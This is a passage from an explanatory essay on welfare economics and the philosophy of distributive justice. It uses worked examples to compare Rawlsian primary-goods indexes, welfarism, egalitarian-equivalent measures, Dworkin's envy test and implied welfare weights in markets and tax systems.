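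It can also be circular, because the agency may need weights to find the worst-off group. Suppose Ana and Ben each stand for a large group, and each group cares most about the good it is short of. If the agency assumes that Ben's group is worst off, it will give food double weight, and Ben will score 12 to Ana's 21. If it assumes that Ana's group is worst off, it will give housing double weight and the scores will be reversed, so either assumption will appear to be correct.

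In practice, Rawls let income and wealth stand in for the whole index. He suggested defining the worst off as people with no more than a typical unskilled worker has, or as those with less than half the median. Arneson, in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, objects that these definitions would include Alfred Doolittle, the cheerful dustman in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*. Someone with plenty of talent and charm who prefers leisure to earning money may live very well on a low income. Rawls responded by adding leisure to the list of primary goods and proposing that anyone who chooses not to work should count as having more of these goods than anyone with a job. This seems sensible, but the weight on leisure comes from a prior judgement that such people shouldn't count as the worst off, so the index isn't being used to find out who the worst off are.

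Using income alone also leaves out powers of office and the social conditions that support self-respect. Rawls sets aside the general index problem in his 1982 essay on primary goods (in Sen and Williams 1982, *Utilitarianism and beyond*). But he admits that income and wealth alone presumably can't settle the choice between democratic socialism and private-property democracy. Workers might have more say over their firms in one system and higher pay in the other, so the choice depends on the relative weight of power and income. He would fix the general form of the index in advance, including the priority of liberty, and leave other details until people know more about their society.

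### A moral judgement

Rawls's most important answer is that the index was never meant to measure satisfaction. He says a utilitarian might write a person's welfare as *w* = *u*(*x*, *y*), where *x* lists the person's circumstances and *y* lists everything about the person that affects their satisfaction, including their abilities and desires. Rawls's index is *g* = *f*(*x*, *p*), where *x* lists only the person's primary goods and *p* describes features that all citizens are presumed to share as free and equal members of society. Since *p* is the same for everyone, two people with the same goods always get the same score. Mona's conversion rate belongs in *y*, so raising it from 6 to 600 does not change her index.

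The weights then depend on how well each good serves two interests that Rawls attributes to every citizen: acting on a sense of justice, and forming, revising and pursuing a view of what makes life good. Choosing the index is, in his words, "a moral and practical problem". If he is right, Arrow's comparison is misleading, because the agency isn't trying to discover a fact about Ana's and Ben's minds. But the two interests are more useful for explaining why liberty matters than for deciding how much housing is worth a unit of food.

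Rawls also had a reason for refusing to look for a single scale of welfare. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had proposed one in 1972, using a method much like Roemer's later treatment of endorphins. Kolm added whatever makes people's tastes differ to the list of things to be ranked, so that everyone would share one ranking of all possible lives.

Rawls imagines a society in which one group values gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while another enjoys risk and competition. Each group dislikes the other's way of life, and he thinks no common ranking of the two exists. People who accepted Kolm's ranking would be what Rawls calls "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty or conviction for a life that ranked higher. Arrow similarly worried that reducing people to a list of qualities denies their individuality, though he was unsure how to defend the thought.

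### Arneson's dilemma

In 1990, Arneson argued that Rawls's weights must come from either a view about how people should live or people's own preferences, and that each option leads to something Rawls rejects. Fleurbaey's paper is largely about this dilemma.

Suppose food counts double for everyone, and Ben, with 1 unit of food and 10 of housing, counts as worse off than Ana. Ben may love his large house and care little about food. If he wouldn't swap places with Ana, he can complain that officials are judging his life by somebody else's values. Arneson regards this as a kind of perfectionism, the view that some things make life better whether or not people want them. Choosing the weights to suit a representative citizen doesn't help Ben if he is unusual. Kaplow (2007) adds in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?* that when a rule counts several kinds of means, departing from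 it can generally make everybody better off.

Alternatively, the weights could follow each person's own preferences. If Ana cares twice as much about food and Ben twice as much about housing, both score 21, and they seem equally well off. But Ben's preferences would be the same if his weights were 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2, and then he would score 210. The agency can learn from his choices only that he cares twice as much about housing as about food. To decide between 21 and 210, it apparently has to know how much Ben gets out of his housing compared with what Ana gets out of her food. Rawls's theory would then become a form of welfarism.

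A defender of fixed weights could reply that the weights needn't rest on any view about the good life. A housing department, for example, may count rooms simply because it can check them. This is a fair reply to the charge of perfectionism, but Ben is still worse off by a standard he doesn't accept.

Arneson had also used the dilemma against Sen's capabilities, which need an index for the same reason primary goods do. This doesn't worry Sen, because he is content to rank only some cases. If everyone agrees that a unit of food is worth somewhere between one and a half and three units of housing, Ben is worse off than Ana at every weight in that range, and the agency doesn't need an exact figure. If reasonable weights run from a half to two, the agency can't rank Ben and Ana. If it then has only one food parcel left, it will have to choose between them on some other ground.

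Welfarism, which Arneson favoured at the time, also has difficulties. He described a person's good as "an empty basket" that each person fills according to their own considered evaluations. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that this view faces a problem when people's evaluations change. In his example, Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, acquire a banker's preferences and succeed as a banker. On a scale from 0 to 1, he now rates his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3. After the change, he would rate the banker's life at 1.

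If the agency uses Paul's present preferences, it ignores how he would see his life as a banker. If it uses his later preferences, it ignores his interest in what sort of person he becomes. Voorhoeve would rather judge welfare by a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognise as valuable, but the goods on that list would need weights too.

Arneson has moved some way from the empty basket view of welfare. In a note to his 1989 paper, he conceded that a theory based on satisfying preferences may need an account of healthy preference formation that isn't based on preferences. In *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, he doubts that satisfying people's basic preferences necessarily does much to make their lives good. Preferences for plovers' eggs and claret, or for popcorn and beer, may be frivolous. With these concessions, welfarism also needs somebody to judge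 what is good for people.

### Market prices

The agency could avoid choosing weights by using market prices, as statisticians do when they add up a country's output. Prices depend on what people want, but some people's wants affect prices more than others'.

Suppose a market offers equal quantities of food and housing. Ana and Ben each spend three-quarters of their money on food, and Mona spends three-quarters of hers on housing. If each has $44, they spend a total of $77 on food and $55 on housing. Because the quantities are equal, the prices of food and housing are in the ratio 7 to 5. If we use 7 and 5 as the weights, a household with 10 units of food and 1 unit of housing scores 75, and a household with 1 unit of food and 10 units of housing scores 57.

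If Mona instead has 88 units of money and the others have 22 each, together they spend 55 on food and 77 on housing. The price ratio becomes 5 to 7, and the two households swap scores. Nobody's tastes have changed and there is no more money than before, but Mona has more of it, so her liking for housing has a larger effect on the price. To judge whether a distribution is fair, the agency shouldn't measure people's shares at prices that depend on that same distribution.

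Equal budgets, as in Dworkin's auction, remove this objection. They also limit how far a utility monster can shift the weights. If Mona's conversion rate rises from 6 to 600 for both goods, she still has 44 units to spend and no reason to spend them differently. If her rate rises only for housing, the most she can do is spend all 44 units on it, which would make the prices equal.

Even with equal budgets, though, a price reflects what other people would pay for something, which may have little to do with how useful it is to its owner. Arneson imagines two badly-off tribes that receive the same subsidy. One uses a psychedelic made from peyote in its ceremonies, and the other uses an alcoholic drink. If the price of the psychedelic rises sharply, the first tribe can afford fewer ceremonies. An agency that adds up money and goods at market prices will still count the tribes' resources as equal,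 and if the first tribe has some of the psychedelic in store, the agency will even count that tribe as richer.

Free time is an even harder case. Suppose other people would pay £100 for an hour of a surgeon's work and £10 for an hour of a cleaner's. At those prices, ten free hours a week count as £1,000 of resources for the surgeon and £100 for the cleaner. If both had to buy their free time out of equal budgets, the surgeon could afford only a tenth as much. Her free time is expensive because other people want her to work, not because she has cultivated an expensive taste for it. Arneson recounts this as a problem for sharing out the ownership of everyone's talents. Dworkin called the problem "the slavery of the talented".

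### Fleurbaey's three conditions

Ben's complaint applies to both fixed weights and prices. But Roemer suggested in 1996 that Arneson had overlooked the possibility of an index that agrees with each person's own ranking of bundles without depending on how much welfare anyone has. Roemer didn't provide such an index, and Fleurbaey shows what we would have to give up to have one.

He considers rankings of situations, where a situation consists of a bundle and the utility function of the person who holds it. The function assigns higher numbers to bundles the person prefers, but nothing requires the index to use those numbers to compare people. Fleurbaey then considers three conditions that someone might want an index to meet:

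- **Respect for preferences.** If a person finds two bundles equally good, the index rates that person as equally well off with either.
- **Ordinal preferences only.** The index uses the order in which people rank bundles and ignores the size of the numbers. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten changes nothing.
- **Independence of irrelevant utilities.** A comparison between Ana with her bundle and Ben with his depends only on the utility each gets from that bundle, and not on what either would get from any other.

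All three sound reasonable, but Fleurbaey proves that an index can meet them together only if it rates everybody as equally well off, whatever they have. (The theorem sets aside people who have nothing at all.)

Suppose, for example, that Ana and Ben hold the same bundle, and Ana's number for it is 20 while Ben's is 200. Under the ordinal condition, we can divide all Ben's numbers by ten without affecting the comparison. Both numbers for the bundle are then 20, and under independence the comparison can't depend on anything else. So any two people with the same bundle must count as equally well off, however different their preferences.

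Now suppose Ana values a unit of food and a unit of housing equally, so she is indifferent between 10 units of each and 20 units of food with no housing. Ben values a unit of housing as much as 19 units of food, so he is indifferent between 20 units of food with no housing and 1 unit of each. Respecting their preferences means counting Ana's two bundles as equal and Ben's two as equal. Since the same bundle counts the same for both people, 10 units of each good must then count as no better than 1 unit of each.

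Fleurbaey also tries a different version of the first condition, which requires the index to rate people as better off with a bundle they prefer. This leads to a contradiction. If Ana prefers 21 units of food to 10 units of each good, and Ben prefers 2 units of each good to 21 units of food, the index would have to rank 2 of each above 10 of each, although they both prefer 10 of each.

So one of the conditions must be dropped. If an index needn't respect preferences, it can use fixed weights and give everyone with the same bundle the same score. Fleurbaey calls all such indexes perfectionist, though he accepts that one might reserve the word for indexes based on a substantive ideal of how to live. A housing department's count of rooms, for example, is perfectionist only in his broader sense.

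An index that can use the size of the utility numbers can rank people by their welfare. This is welfarism, and it makes the ranking depend on the conversion rate again. Welfare in the example is the square root of the rate times the share, so raising Mona's rate from 6 to 600 makes her ten times as well off with the same bundle. That change does not affect an ordinal index, because her ranking of bundles stays the same. If Ben's rate is 0.02, the welfare index puts him at the bottom.

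Dropping independence allows a third kind of index, which respects preferences without using the size of the numbers. One example is an egalitarian-equivalent measure, which rates a person's bundle by the multiple of a fixed reference bundle that the person finds equally good. Roemer had this possibility in mind.

Fleurbaey proves that Arneson's dilemma can be avoided only by giving up independence. If independence holds, an index that fully respects preferences must be welfarist, and one that uses only ordinal preferences must be perfectionist in Fleurbaey's sense.

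Fleurbaey sees little reason to accept independence. Ana and Ben have 11 units of food and 11 of housing between them, so an equal share would be 5.5 of each. Suppose Ana thinks a unit of food is worth three of housing, and Ben thinks it is worth two. Ana prefers her 10 units of food and 1 of housing to an equal share, while Ben prefers an equal share to his 1 unit of food and 10 of housing. That seems a good reason to think Ben is worse off, and we don't need to know how much welfare either of them has. Independence excludes this comparison because it depends on how they rank a bundle that neither of them holds, and Arneson's dilemma holds only if we accept independence.

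## Resource measures and what people themselves prefer

If one person has more of every good than another, that person ranks ahead whatever positive weights the goods are given. An agency could therefore try to avoid arguing about weights by acting only on such cases. Sen recommended roughly this, calling it the "intersection approach". Even its clearest judgements can favour a division that everybody dislikes, though the approach looks about as safe as a resource measure could be.

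### A larger division that nobody wants

Suppose Ana values a unit of food as much as three units of housing, and Ben values a unit of housing as much as three units of food. If *a* is the number of units of food and *b* the number of units of housing, 3*a* + *b* describes Ana's preferences and *a* + 3*b* describes Ben's. An agency has to choose between two divisions:

| Division | Ana's food and housing | Ben's food and housing | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
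|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 31 | 31 |
| Y | 2 and 11 | 11 and 2 | 17 | 17 |

An official who knows what is in each bundle but not who gets it has good reason to choose Y. Y's bundle of 11 and 2 has more of both goods than X's 10 and 1, and its bundle of 2 and 11 has more of both than X's 1 and 10. But Ana and Ben both prefer X, because Y gives each of them the bundle that suits the other, so choosing Y violates the Pareto principle.

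Comparing the people one at a time leads to a contradiction. Ben in Y is better off than Ana in X judged by resources, and Ana is better off in X than in Y judged by her own preferences. Ana in Y is better off than Ben in X judged by resources, and Ben is better off in X than in Y judged by his own preferences. Together, these rankings imply that Ben in Y is better off than himself. Fleurbaey explains that a person can have more of everything than someone else and still be much further from the mix of goods he or she likes.

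The economists Brun and Tungodden proved in *The indexing impasse* (1998) that the intersection approach is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has the same preferences. They later published the result in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (2004).

To see why any difference is enough, suppose Ana and Ben rank two bundles in opposite orders. Distribution X gives each of them the bundle they prefer. Distribution Y swaps the bundles and adds a little of every good to both. If the addition is small enough, both people still prefer X, even though both bundles contain more of every good in Y. Even if Ana valued food only 10 percent more than housing, and Ben valued housing only 10 percent more than food, adding 0.4 of a unit of each good to the swapped bundles would leave both preferring X.

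An obvious reply is that Ana and Ben should trade. Y contains 13 units of each good and X only 11, so if they swapped bundles in Y, each would have a bundle worth 35. This reply works well when people can trade, but less well for health care or education, which people often can't sell to each other. A further problem is that a measure that ignores who holds which bundle counts the swap as no change, even though both people gain from it.

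Comparing the options open to people, instead of the bundles they end up with, doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose each person has a menu that includes anything up to the amounts in the table. Ben's menu in Y includes everything on Ana's menu in X and more, but both people would still prefer their menus from X. Fleurbaey grants that a badly composed menu is less bad than a badly composed bundle, because it leaves some choice, but says it would be better still to let people's preferences shape the menu.

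The conflict can't arise when there is only one good and everyone wants more of it, so it didn't come up when Ben, Ana and Mona were dividing 132 units.

### Taking from someone who has more of everything

An egalitarian agency also wants to help the person who has less. A very modest policy, which requires no weights, would approve transfers from someone with more of every good to someone with less, provided that the giver still has more afterwards. Fleurbaey credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard, among others, with showing that a ranking of divisions can't both favour such transfers and satisfy the Pareto principle when preferences differ (*Disparate Goods and Rawls's Difference Principle*, 1979). Fleurbaey and Trannoy worked out how far this conflict extends (*The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, 2003).

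Ana and Ben, with the same preferences as before, can illustrate it with four divisions:

| Division | Ana's food and housing | Ben's food and housing | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 0 | 15 and 11 | 36 | 48 |
| 2 | 13 and 5 | 14 and 6 | 44 | 32 |
| 3 | 11 and 15 | 0 and 12 | 48 | 36 |
| 4 | 6 and 14 | 5 and 13 | 32 | 44 |

In division 1, Ben has more of both goods. Moving 1 unit of food and 5 of housing to Ana produces division 2, where he is still slightly ahead, so the agency approves the transfer under its policy. Both people prefer division 3 to division 2, so it approves that change under the Pareto principle. Ana now has more of both goods, so the agency approves moving 5 units of food and 1 of housing to Ben, which produces division 4. Both people prefer division 1 to division 4, so the fourth approved change brings the agency back to where it started.

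Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that this can happen whenever at least two people in a population have different preferences. They assume that people want more of every good, that their preferences don't jump when a bundle changes slightly, and that they like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse one. They let the agency leave many pairs of divisions unranked, as long as its rankings don't contradict one another. Giving one principle priority and using the other only where the first gives no ranking doesn't help, because the same circle appears whichever comes first.

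The circle above relies on a changing stock. Divisions 1 and 2 contain 27 units of food and 11 of housing, while divisions 3 and 4 contain 11 of food and 27 of housing. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the two principles are compatible when the stock is fixed and there are only two people. If Ben has more of everything than Ana, he has more than half of everything. No change that he welcomes can leave him with less than half of everything, so every transfer goes from him to Ana. She gains at every step, so she can't end up where she began.

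With three people, the same cycle can arise even when the stock of goods is fixed. Suppose there are 50 units of each good and Mona holds whatever Ana and Ben don't. She has 23 units of food and 39 of housing in divisions 1 and 2, and 39 of food and 23 of housing in divisions 3 and 4. If she values the two goods equally, she is indifferent between these bundles, so Ana and Ben can go through the cycle without making her worse off.

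The conflict remains even if a change counts as better only when everyone gains. Mona can first give Ana a tenth of a unit of each good, which the policy approves because Mona has more of everything. Mona then also gains slightly from the next step. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that the conflict exists for any number of people above two, if the agency's method has to work for all possible preferences.

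This is a serious problem for ranking every possible division, including the wasteful ones, but less serious for choosing a final one. Fleurbaey and Trannoy suggest that the agency could consider only divisions in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, and pick one in which no person has more of everything than another. This helps less when an official has to choose between two flawed reforms.

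### Ties and small additions

Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, defend a much broader theorem, which they proved in 2001. It covers every method that assigns a number to each complete description of the world and bases that number at least partly on something other than people's welfare. If the number is continuous in some good that everybody wants, meaning that it doesn't jump when people get slightly more of that good, the method must sometimes rank one situation above another that everybody strictly prefers. Kaplow and Shavell explicitly include methods that judge people's positions by their capabilities.

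Ana finds 10 units of food and 1 of housing exactly as good as 9 of food and 4 of housing, since both are worth 31 to her. Ben is indifferent between 1 unit of food with 10 of housing and 4 of food with 9 of housing. Suppose the agency simply counts units. If each has the first bundle, they score 11 each. If each has the second, they score 13 each, so the agency ranks the second division higher even though Ana and Ben are both indifferent between the two.

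If both people in the lower-ranked division get another half unit of each good, their scores rise only to 12, so the agency still ranks that division lower. But each person's bundle is now worth 33, and both prefer it. Any method that uses something other than welfare will sometimes rank one division above another when the people themselves are indifferent. If the method is continuous, a small enough addition to the lower-ranked division won't reverse the ranking.

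In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) argues that logic does not require continuity. An agency could rank divisions by welfare and use fairness only to break ties. Adding even a tiny amount to everyone's bundle in the lower-ranked of two tied divisions would then reverse the ranking, so the agency would never contradict a unanimous preference. His objection defeats the claim that every non-welfarist method violates the Pareto principle, but the method is nearly useless against a utility monster. An agency that maximises total welfare first gives Mona her 130.9 units before it considers fairness.

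Chang's main proposal is more useful here. It treats a fair division as something everyone has a right to, but which they can all agree to give up. Suppose Ana and Ben have a right to equal shares of 11 units of food and 11 of housing. Each share contains 5.5 units of food and 5.5 of housing, and is worth 22 to its owner. They would both agree to give Ana all the food and Ben all the housing, because each would then have goods worth 33 to them. If a monster asked them for everything, they would refuse and keep their right to equal shares, however much the monster would gain.

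Kaplow and Shavell object that on such a theory the tiniest saving in administrative costs could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone prefers the cheaper option, including the people who are treated unfairly. Kaplow and Shavell also call it absurd that the ranking of two options should depend on whether a third is available. But rights that people can waive normally work this way, because whether someone accepts an offer depends on what they could insist on if they refused it.

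### Measuring everyone against one bundle

In 1978 the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a standard of equality based on people's own preferences. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is a single bundle that each person finds as good as what they have. Fleurbaey's egalitarian-equivalent measure applies this standard by scoring each person according to the multiple of the reference bundle that they find as good as what they have.

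Suppose the reference bundle is 1 unit of food and 1 of housing. To Ana, *λ* such bundles are worth 3*λ* + *λ* = 4*λ*. Her bundle in X is worth 31, so her score is 31/4, or 7.75. In Y her score is 17/4, or 4.25. Ben gets the same scores, because *λ* reference bundles are also worth 4*λ* to him. The measure therefore ranks X above Y, as both of them do. It can never go against a unanimous preference, since a bundle that someone likes better is always worth a larger multiple of the reference bundle to them.

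If we multiply all Ben's utility numbers by 1,000, his bundle in X is worth 31,000 and *λ* reference bundles are worth 4,000*λ*, so his score is still 7.75. Stronger feelings about everything can't turn anyone into a utility monster by this measure. With only one good, a person's score is simply the number of units they have, so equalising scores means giving everyone 44 of the 132 units, even if Mona's conversion rate is 600. But Ben also gets only 44 if his rate is 0.02, so the measure has the same weakness as the equal split.

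Kaplow and Shavell's theorem does not rule this measure out. For fixed preferences, Ana's score is her utility divided by 4, so a society that uses the scores relies only on utilities. But the formula changes from one society to another. When Ben's numbers are 1,000 times larger, the agency divides them by 4,000. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang raised this point against the theorem in 2003, arguing that welfarism as economists usually define it requires the same formula for every society. Kaplow and Shavell agree that their result covers different societies only under further assumptions. They consider those assumptions compelling, but say that their real targets, such as the principle that the punishment should fit the crime, use information other than utilities even within a single society.

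The measure also partly preserves the idea that a person with more resources should score higher. If Ana has 8 units of each good and Ben has 7 of each, she scores higher whatever their preferences are, because both bundles are multiples of the reference bundle. This can fail for other bundles. If Ben has 11 units of the first good and 2 of the second, he scores 4.25, while Ana scores 7.75 with 10 and 1, even though she has less of both goods.

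Fleurbaey proves that a measure that fully respects preferences can treat more of everything as better for everyone only within a set of bundles where, of any two, one has at least as much of every good as the other. He also proves that if such a measure does this and is continuous, it has to ignore the size of people's utility numbers and give up the independence condition behind Arneson's dilemma.

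### The choice of reference

If the reference bundle is 1 unit of food and no housing, it is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, so in X she scores 10.3 and he scores 31. An agency that gives priority to the lowest score would help Ana. If the reference were 1 unit of housing and no food, the scores would be reversed and the agency would help Ben. Nothing about either person or their goods has changed, so choosing the reference amounts to making an ethical judgement about whom to help.

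The choice of reference bundle can greatly change who gets what. Suppose the agency divides 11 units of food and 11 of housing to make the lowest score as high as possible. If the reference bundle has equal amounts of both goods, Ana gets all the food, Ben gets all the housing, and each scores 8.25. If it contains only food, Ana gets all the food and 6.6 units of housing, and Ben gets the remaining 4.4 units of housing. Each then scores 13.2, even though Ana has more of both goods and Ben would much rather have her bundle.

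If Ben's taste for housing becomes so strong that one unit is worth 300 units of food to him, he gets only a twentieth of a unit of housing under the food-only reference, and Ana gets everything else. Because he hardly cares about food, he would need a very large amount of it to match even a little housing, so the measure counts him as rich. Multiplying all his utility numbers by 1,000 had no effect, but changing how much he likes one good relative to another leaves him with almost nothing. So one person can still end up with almost the whole stock, even though nobody has compared people's welfare.

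A reference bundle in the same proportions as the stock prevents this. An equal split gives everyone the same fraction of the stock and therefore the same score. The agency raises the lowest score as far as it can, so nobody ends up with a bundle they consider worse than an equal share. Ben then keeps about 8.8 units of housing even when his taste for it is that strong.

Fleurbaey traces the idea that people have a right to an equal share of the stock to the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus, who wrote about fair division in 1948. This right is an attractive basis for choosing the reference, and it is the main thing that keeps any one person from taking everything. But it is a view about what people are entitled to, which no survey of their preferences could establish.

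The method Fleurbaey and Trannoy propose for ranking whole divisions also needs a reference, in this case a fixed proportion between the goods. For each division, they ask how large a stock in that proportion an agency could divide efficiently without giving anyone more of everything than anyone else or making anyone better off than in the actual division. With equal amounts of food and housing, the answer is 10.3 units of each for X and 5.7 for Y, so X ranks higher. The method respects unanimous preferences, but the score no longer depends in any simple way on who has more than whom in the actual division.

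### Equal money and the envy test

Dworkin's auction doesn't need a reference bundle. According to Pomona College's course notes, Dworkin wanted a person's share to depend on both their own tastes and the tastes of the people who go without what that person takes. Identical bundles reflect neither, and satisfying everyone equally doesn't reflect what other people give up. An auction reflects both sets of tastes through people's bids and the prices they face.

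The castaways bid with equal amounts of money, and prices move until buyers want exactly the amount on sale. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 11 tokens to bid for 11 units of food and 11 of housing. At one token per unit, Ana spends everything on food, Ben spends everything on housing, and nothing is left over.

Dworkin checks the result with what he calls the envy test, which a division passes if nobody would rather have someone else's whole bundle, whether or not anyone feels envious. An ideal auction's result passes because everyone bids with the same amount of money. Ana could have bought what Ben bought, so if she chose something else, she doesn't prefer his bundle.

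The test also distinguishes X from Y. In X, Ana and Ben each value their own bundle at 31 and the other's at 13, so both prefer their own. In Y, each values their own bundle at 17 and the other's at 35, so both prefer the other's. Multiplying Ben's utility numbers by 1,000 makes no difference, because each comparison concerns one person's view of two bundles. A monster also couldn't buy more than its money allowed.

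The auction also protects everyone else. With two bidders, half of every good costs half of all the money, which is one person's budget. Each person can therefore afford an equal share of everything, and will end up with something they like at least as much. The same is true for any number of bidders, whatever their tastes.

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *Dworkin's auction* (2004) that Dworkin misunderstood how the auction works, and that it has no conceptual connection to the envy test. The example supports this. If the agency gives Ana and Ben 5.5 units of each good each, the division passes the test without any bidding. If they bid with very unequal amounts of money, the result will usually fail the test, so the equal money matters far more than the auction.

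Heath also argues that Dworkin overlooked how idealised the conditions are. Dworkin concluded that equality creates a presumption in favour of distributing resources through markets, and Heath denies that this follows. In real markets, some sellers can set their own prices, buyers know little about much of what is on sale, and people have very unequal sums of money to spend. Heath thinks Dworkin burdened resource egalitarianism with unnecessary commitments. A defender of equal resources can keep the envy test and be as sceptical about markets as the evidence warrants.

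The test alone allows many different divisions, however. With 11 units of each good, Ana could have all the food and 3.6 units of housing, and Ben still wouldn't prefer her bundle to his own 7.4 units of housing. The auction narrows the choice here, but it doesn't always produce a single result. In an example from Pomona College's notes, Bob gets 4 baskets of eggs and John gets 2, and more than one set of prices could clear the market. At one set, Bob gets 1 bottle of wine and John gets 5. At another, Bob gets 2 and John gets 4. Both results pass the envy test, so Dworkin's theory gives no basis for ranking one above the other, though Bob and John would care which they got.

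The test is also poor at ranking divisions that fail it. One possible rule counts a transfer as an improvement whenever the recipient envies the giver and the giver doesn't envy the recipient. Fleurbaey and Trannoy point out that their precise version of this rule is even more demanding than approving transfers from people who have more of everything. It therefore leads to the same kind of circle.

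### What preferences can't settle

These methods don't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, but they leave Ben badly off if he benefits little from anything. At a rate of 0.02, he has no reason to prefer Mona's 44 units to his own 44, so he passes the envy test. But he might prefer to have both her units and her capacity to benefit from them. Dworkin includes physical and mental abilities among a person's resources for this reason, and turns to hypothetical insurance because the castaways can't auction abilities.

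Someone whose tastes change after the auction may also have no claim. A castaway who bought potatoes and then tires of them can complain only if she would rather have someone else's entire bundle. This seems reasonable for Louis and his plovers' eggs, but it is harder on Paul, who dislikes fishing through no choice of his own.

All these methods also assume that people's preferences are a good guide to what they should have. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think an agency can still compare bundles directly when it lacks information about preferences or has moral reasons not to use it. For example, many countries have no market for postgraduate education, so nobody knows how much of other goods people would give up for it. The black market in kidneys does show how little some of the poorest people will accept for one, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy doubt that we would want to use that information in judging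 how well a society is doing.

If Ana preferred X only because she did not know her home had asbestos in its walls, the official who wanted to give her more housing would have a better case for Y. But the official would be relying on a view of what is good for Ana, which he or she would have to defend to her.

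## Whether every division implies weights on people's welfare

An agency can apply the equal split, the envy test or the egalitarian-equivalent measure without comparing Ben's welfare with Mona's. But a result in economics suggests that the division implies such a comparison anyway. A division is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Under standard conditions, every efficient division maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, for some set of weights. So whoever chooses an efficient division also seems to choose the weights, and so how much Mona's welfare counts against Ben's.

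### From shares to weights

Suppose the agency multiplies each person's welfare by a weight *w* and maximises the total. Giving a person one extra unit then adds ½*w*√(*k*/*x*) to the total. At the best division this amount must be the same for all three people, as in the unweighted case. The weights are therefore proportional to √(*x*/*k*), and anyone who knows the shares and the rates can calculate them. Only the ratios between the weights matter. The table gives shares and weights for Ben, Ana and Mona in that order.

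| Division | Shares | Implied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare | 24, 36, 72 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Equal shares | 44, 44, 44 | 0.71, 0.58, 0.41 |
| Equal welfare | 66, 44, 22 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Shares drawn from a hat | 24, 72, 36 | 1.4, 2, 1 |

On this reading, the equal split gives Mona's welfare just over half the weight of Ben's. If her rate rises to 600, her implied weight falls to 0.04, a seventeenth of his.

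Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that the outcome of a competitive market also maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, which is how much they gain from a little more money. If Ben, Ana and Mona all had a rate of 3 but owned 4, 28 and 100 units, their weights would be 2, 5.3 and 10. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper, the market gives most weight to the desires of those with the least need. "Need" has to mean marginal gain here, because under equal shares the largest weight goes to Ben, who gains least from an extra unit but is also the worst off.

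Negishi wanted to prove that a market equilibrium exists. The procedure starts with any set of weights, finds the division that maximises the weighted sum, and calculates the prices that go with it. People whose bundles cost more than their incomes are then given lower weights, and people whose bundles cost less are given higher ones. Negishi showed that some set of weights makes everyone's bundle cost exactly what they have to spend, so in this proof the budgets determine the weights. An agency that gives everybody 44 tokens has fixed the weights only in the sense that an economist could calculate them afterwards.

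The result also has limits. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, state the usual condition, which is that the set of possible welfare combinations is closed and convex. Convexity means, roughly, that if two combinations are possible, so is any mixture of them. Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment, which is worth 10 to either Ben or Ana if one of them gets all of it, but only 4 to each if they split it. Splitting is efficient, because neither alternative is better for both patients. But no weights give splitting the highest total. With equal weights it scores 8 against 10, and unequal weights put one of the alternatives further ahead. If the hospital can toss a coin for the whole course, each patient's expected benefit is 5 instead of 4, so splitting is no longer efficient.

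Weights of zero can also allow waste. Suppose Mona's rate is 600, her welfare can't rise above 20, and the agency counts only her welfare. All divisions that give her at least two-thirds of a unit are then equally good, including one in which she has all 132 units and wastes nearly all of them. Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. The agency first counts only Mona's welfare, then chooses among the tied divisions using positive weights for everyone. Che and colleagues prove that a combination of welfare levels is efficient exactly when some sequence of such rounds selects it.

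These repairs matter only in edge cases. With one divisible good and the square-root formula, every division of the full 132 units implies weights on people's welfare, even the one drawn from a hat.

### Weights in tax systems

Economists have applied the same reasoning to governments. In the inverse-optimum method, they assume that a country's tax schedule is the best one by the government's own standards, then work out what those standards must be. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) applies this method to all American income tax returns for 2012.

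The calculation starts from the cost of a small tax cut. If nobody changed their behaviour, giving $1 to people at any income level would cost the government $1. But Hendren estimates that an extra $1 for low earners through the earned income tax credit costs about $1.15, because people adjust their earnings to get more of the credit. An extra $1 for people with high incomes costs about $0.65, because they earn more when their tax rate falls and pay tax on the extra earnings. If the government can't improve the tax schedule by its own standards, the last dollar of revenue must do equal good by those standards whichever income group it is spent on. An extra dollar for a poor person must therefore be worth about 1.77 times as much to the government as an extra dollar for a rich one (1.15/0.65).

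These are weights on dollars. To turn them into weights on welfare, we have to know how much a dollar adds to each person's welfare. Suppose the rich person has sixteen times as much to spend, and both have the same conversion rate in the square-root formula. A dollar then adds four times as much to the poor person's welfare, so a government that values a dollar to the poor person 1.77 times as much is counting the rich person's welfare about 2.3 times as heavily. If welfare rises with the logarithm of spending instead, the figure is 9. We can't tell from tax returns which formula is right, so we have to start by assuming the welfare comparison that the method was supposed to uncover.

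Hendren also shows that the 1.77 can be treated as an exchange rate between a poor person's dollars and a rich person's, rather than as a value judgement. Suppose a project is worth $1 to a poor person and costs a rich person $1.50. If the government taxes away the poor person's gain, it raises $1.15, which pays for a tax cut worth $1.77 to the rich person. The rich person is then 27 cents ahead and the poor person has lost nothing, so the argument relies only on the Pareto principle.

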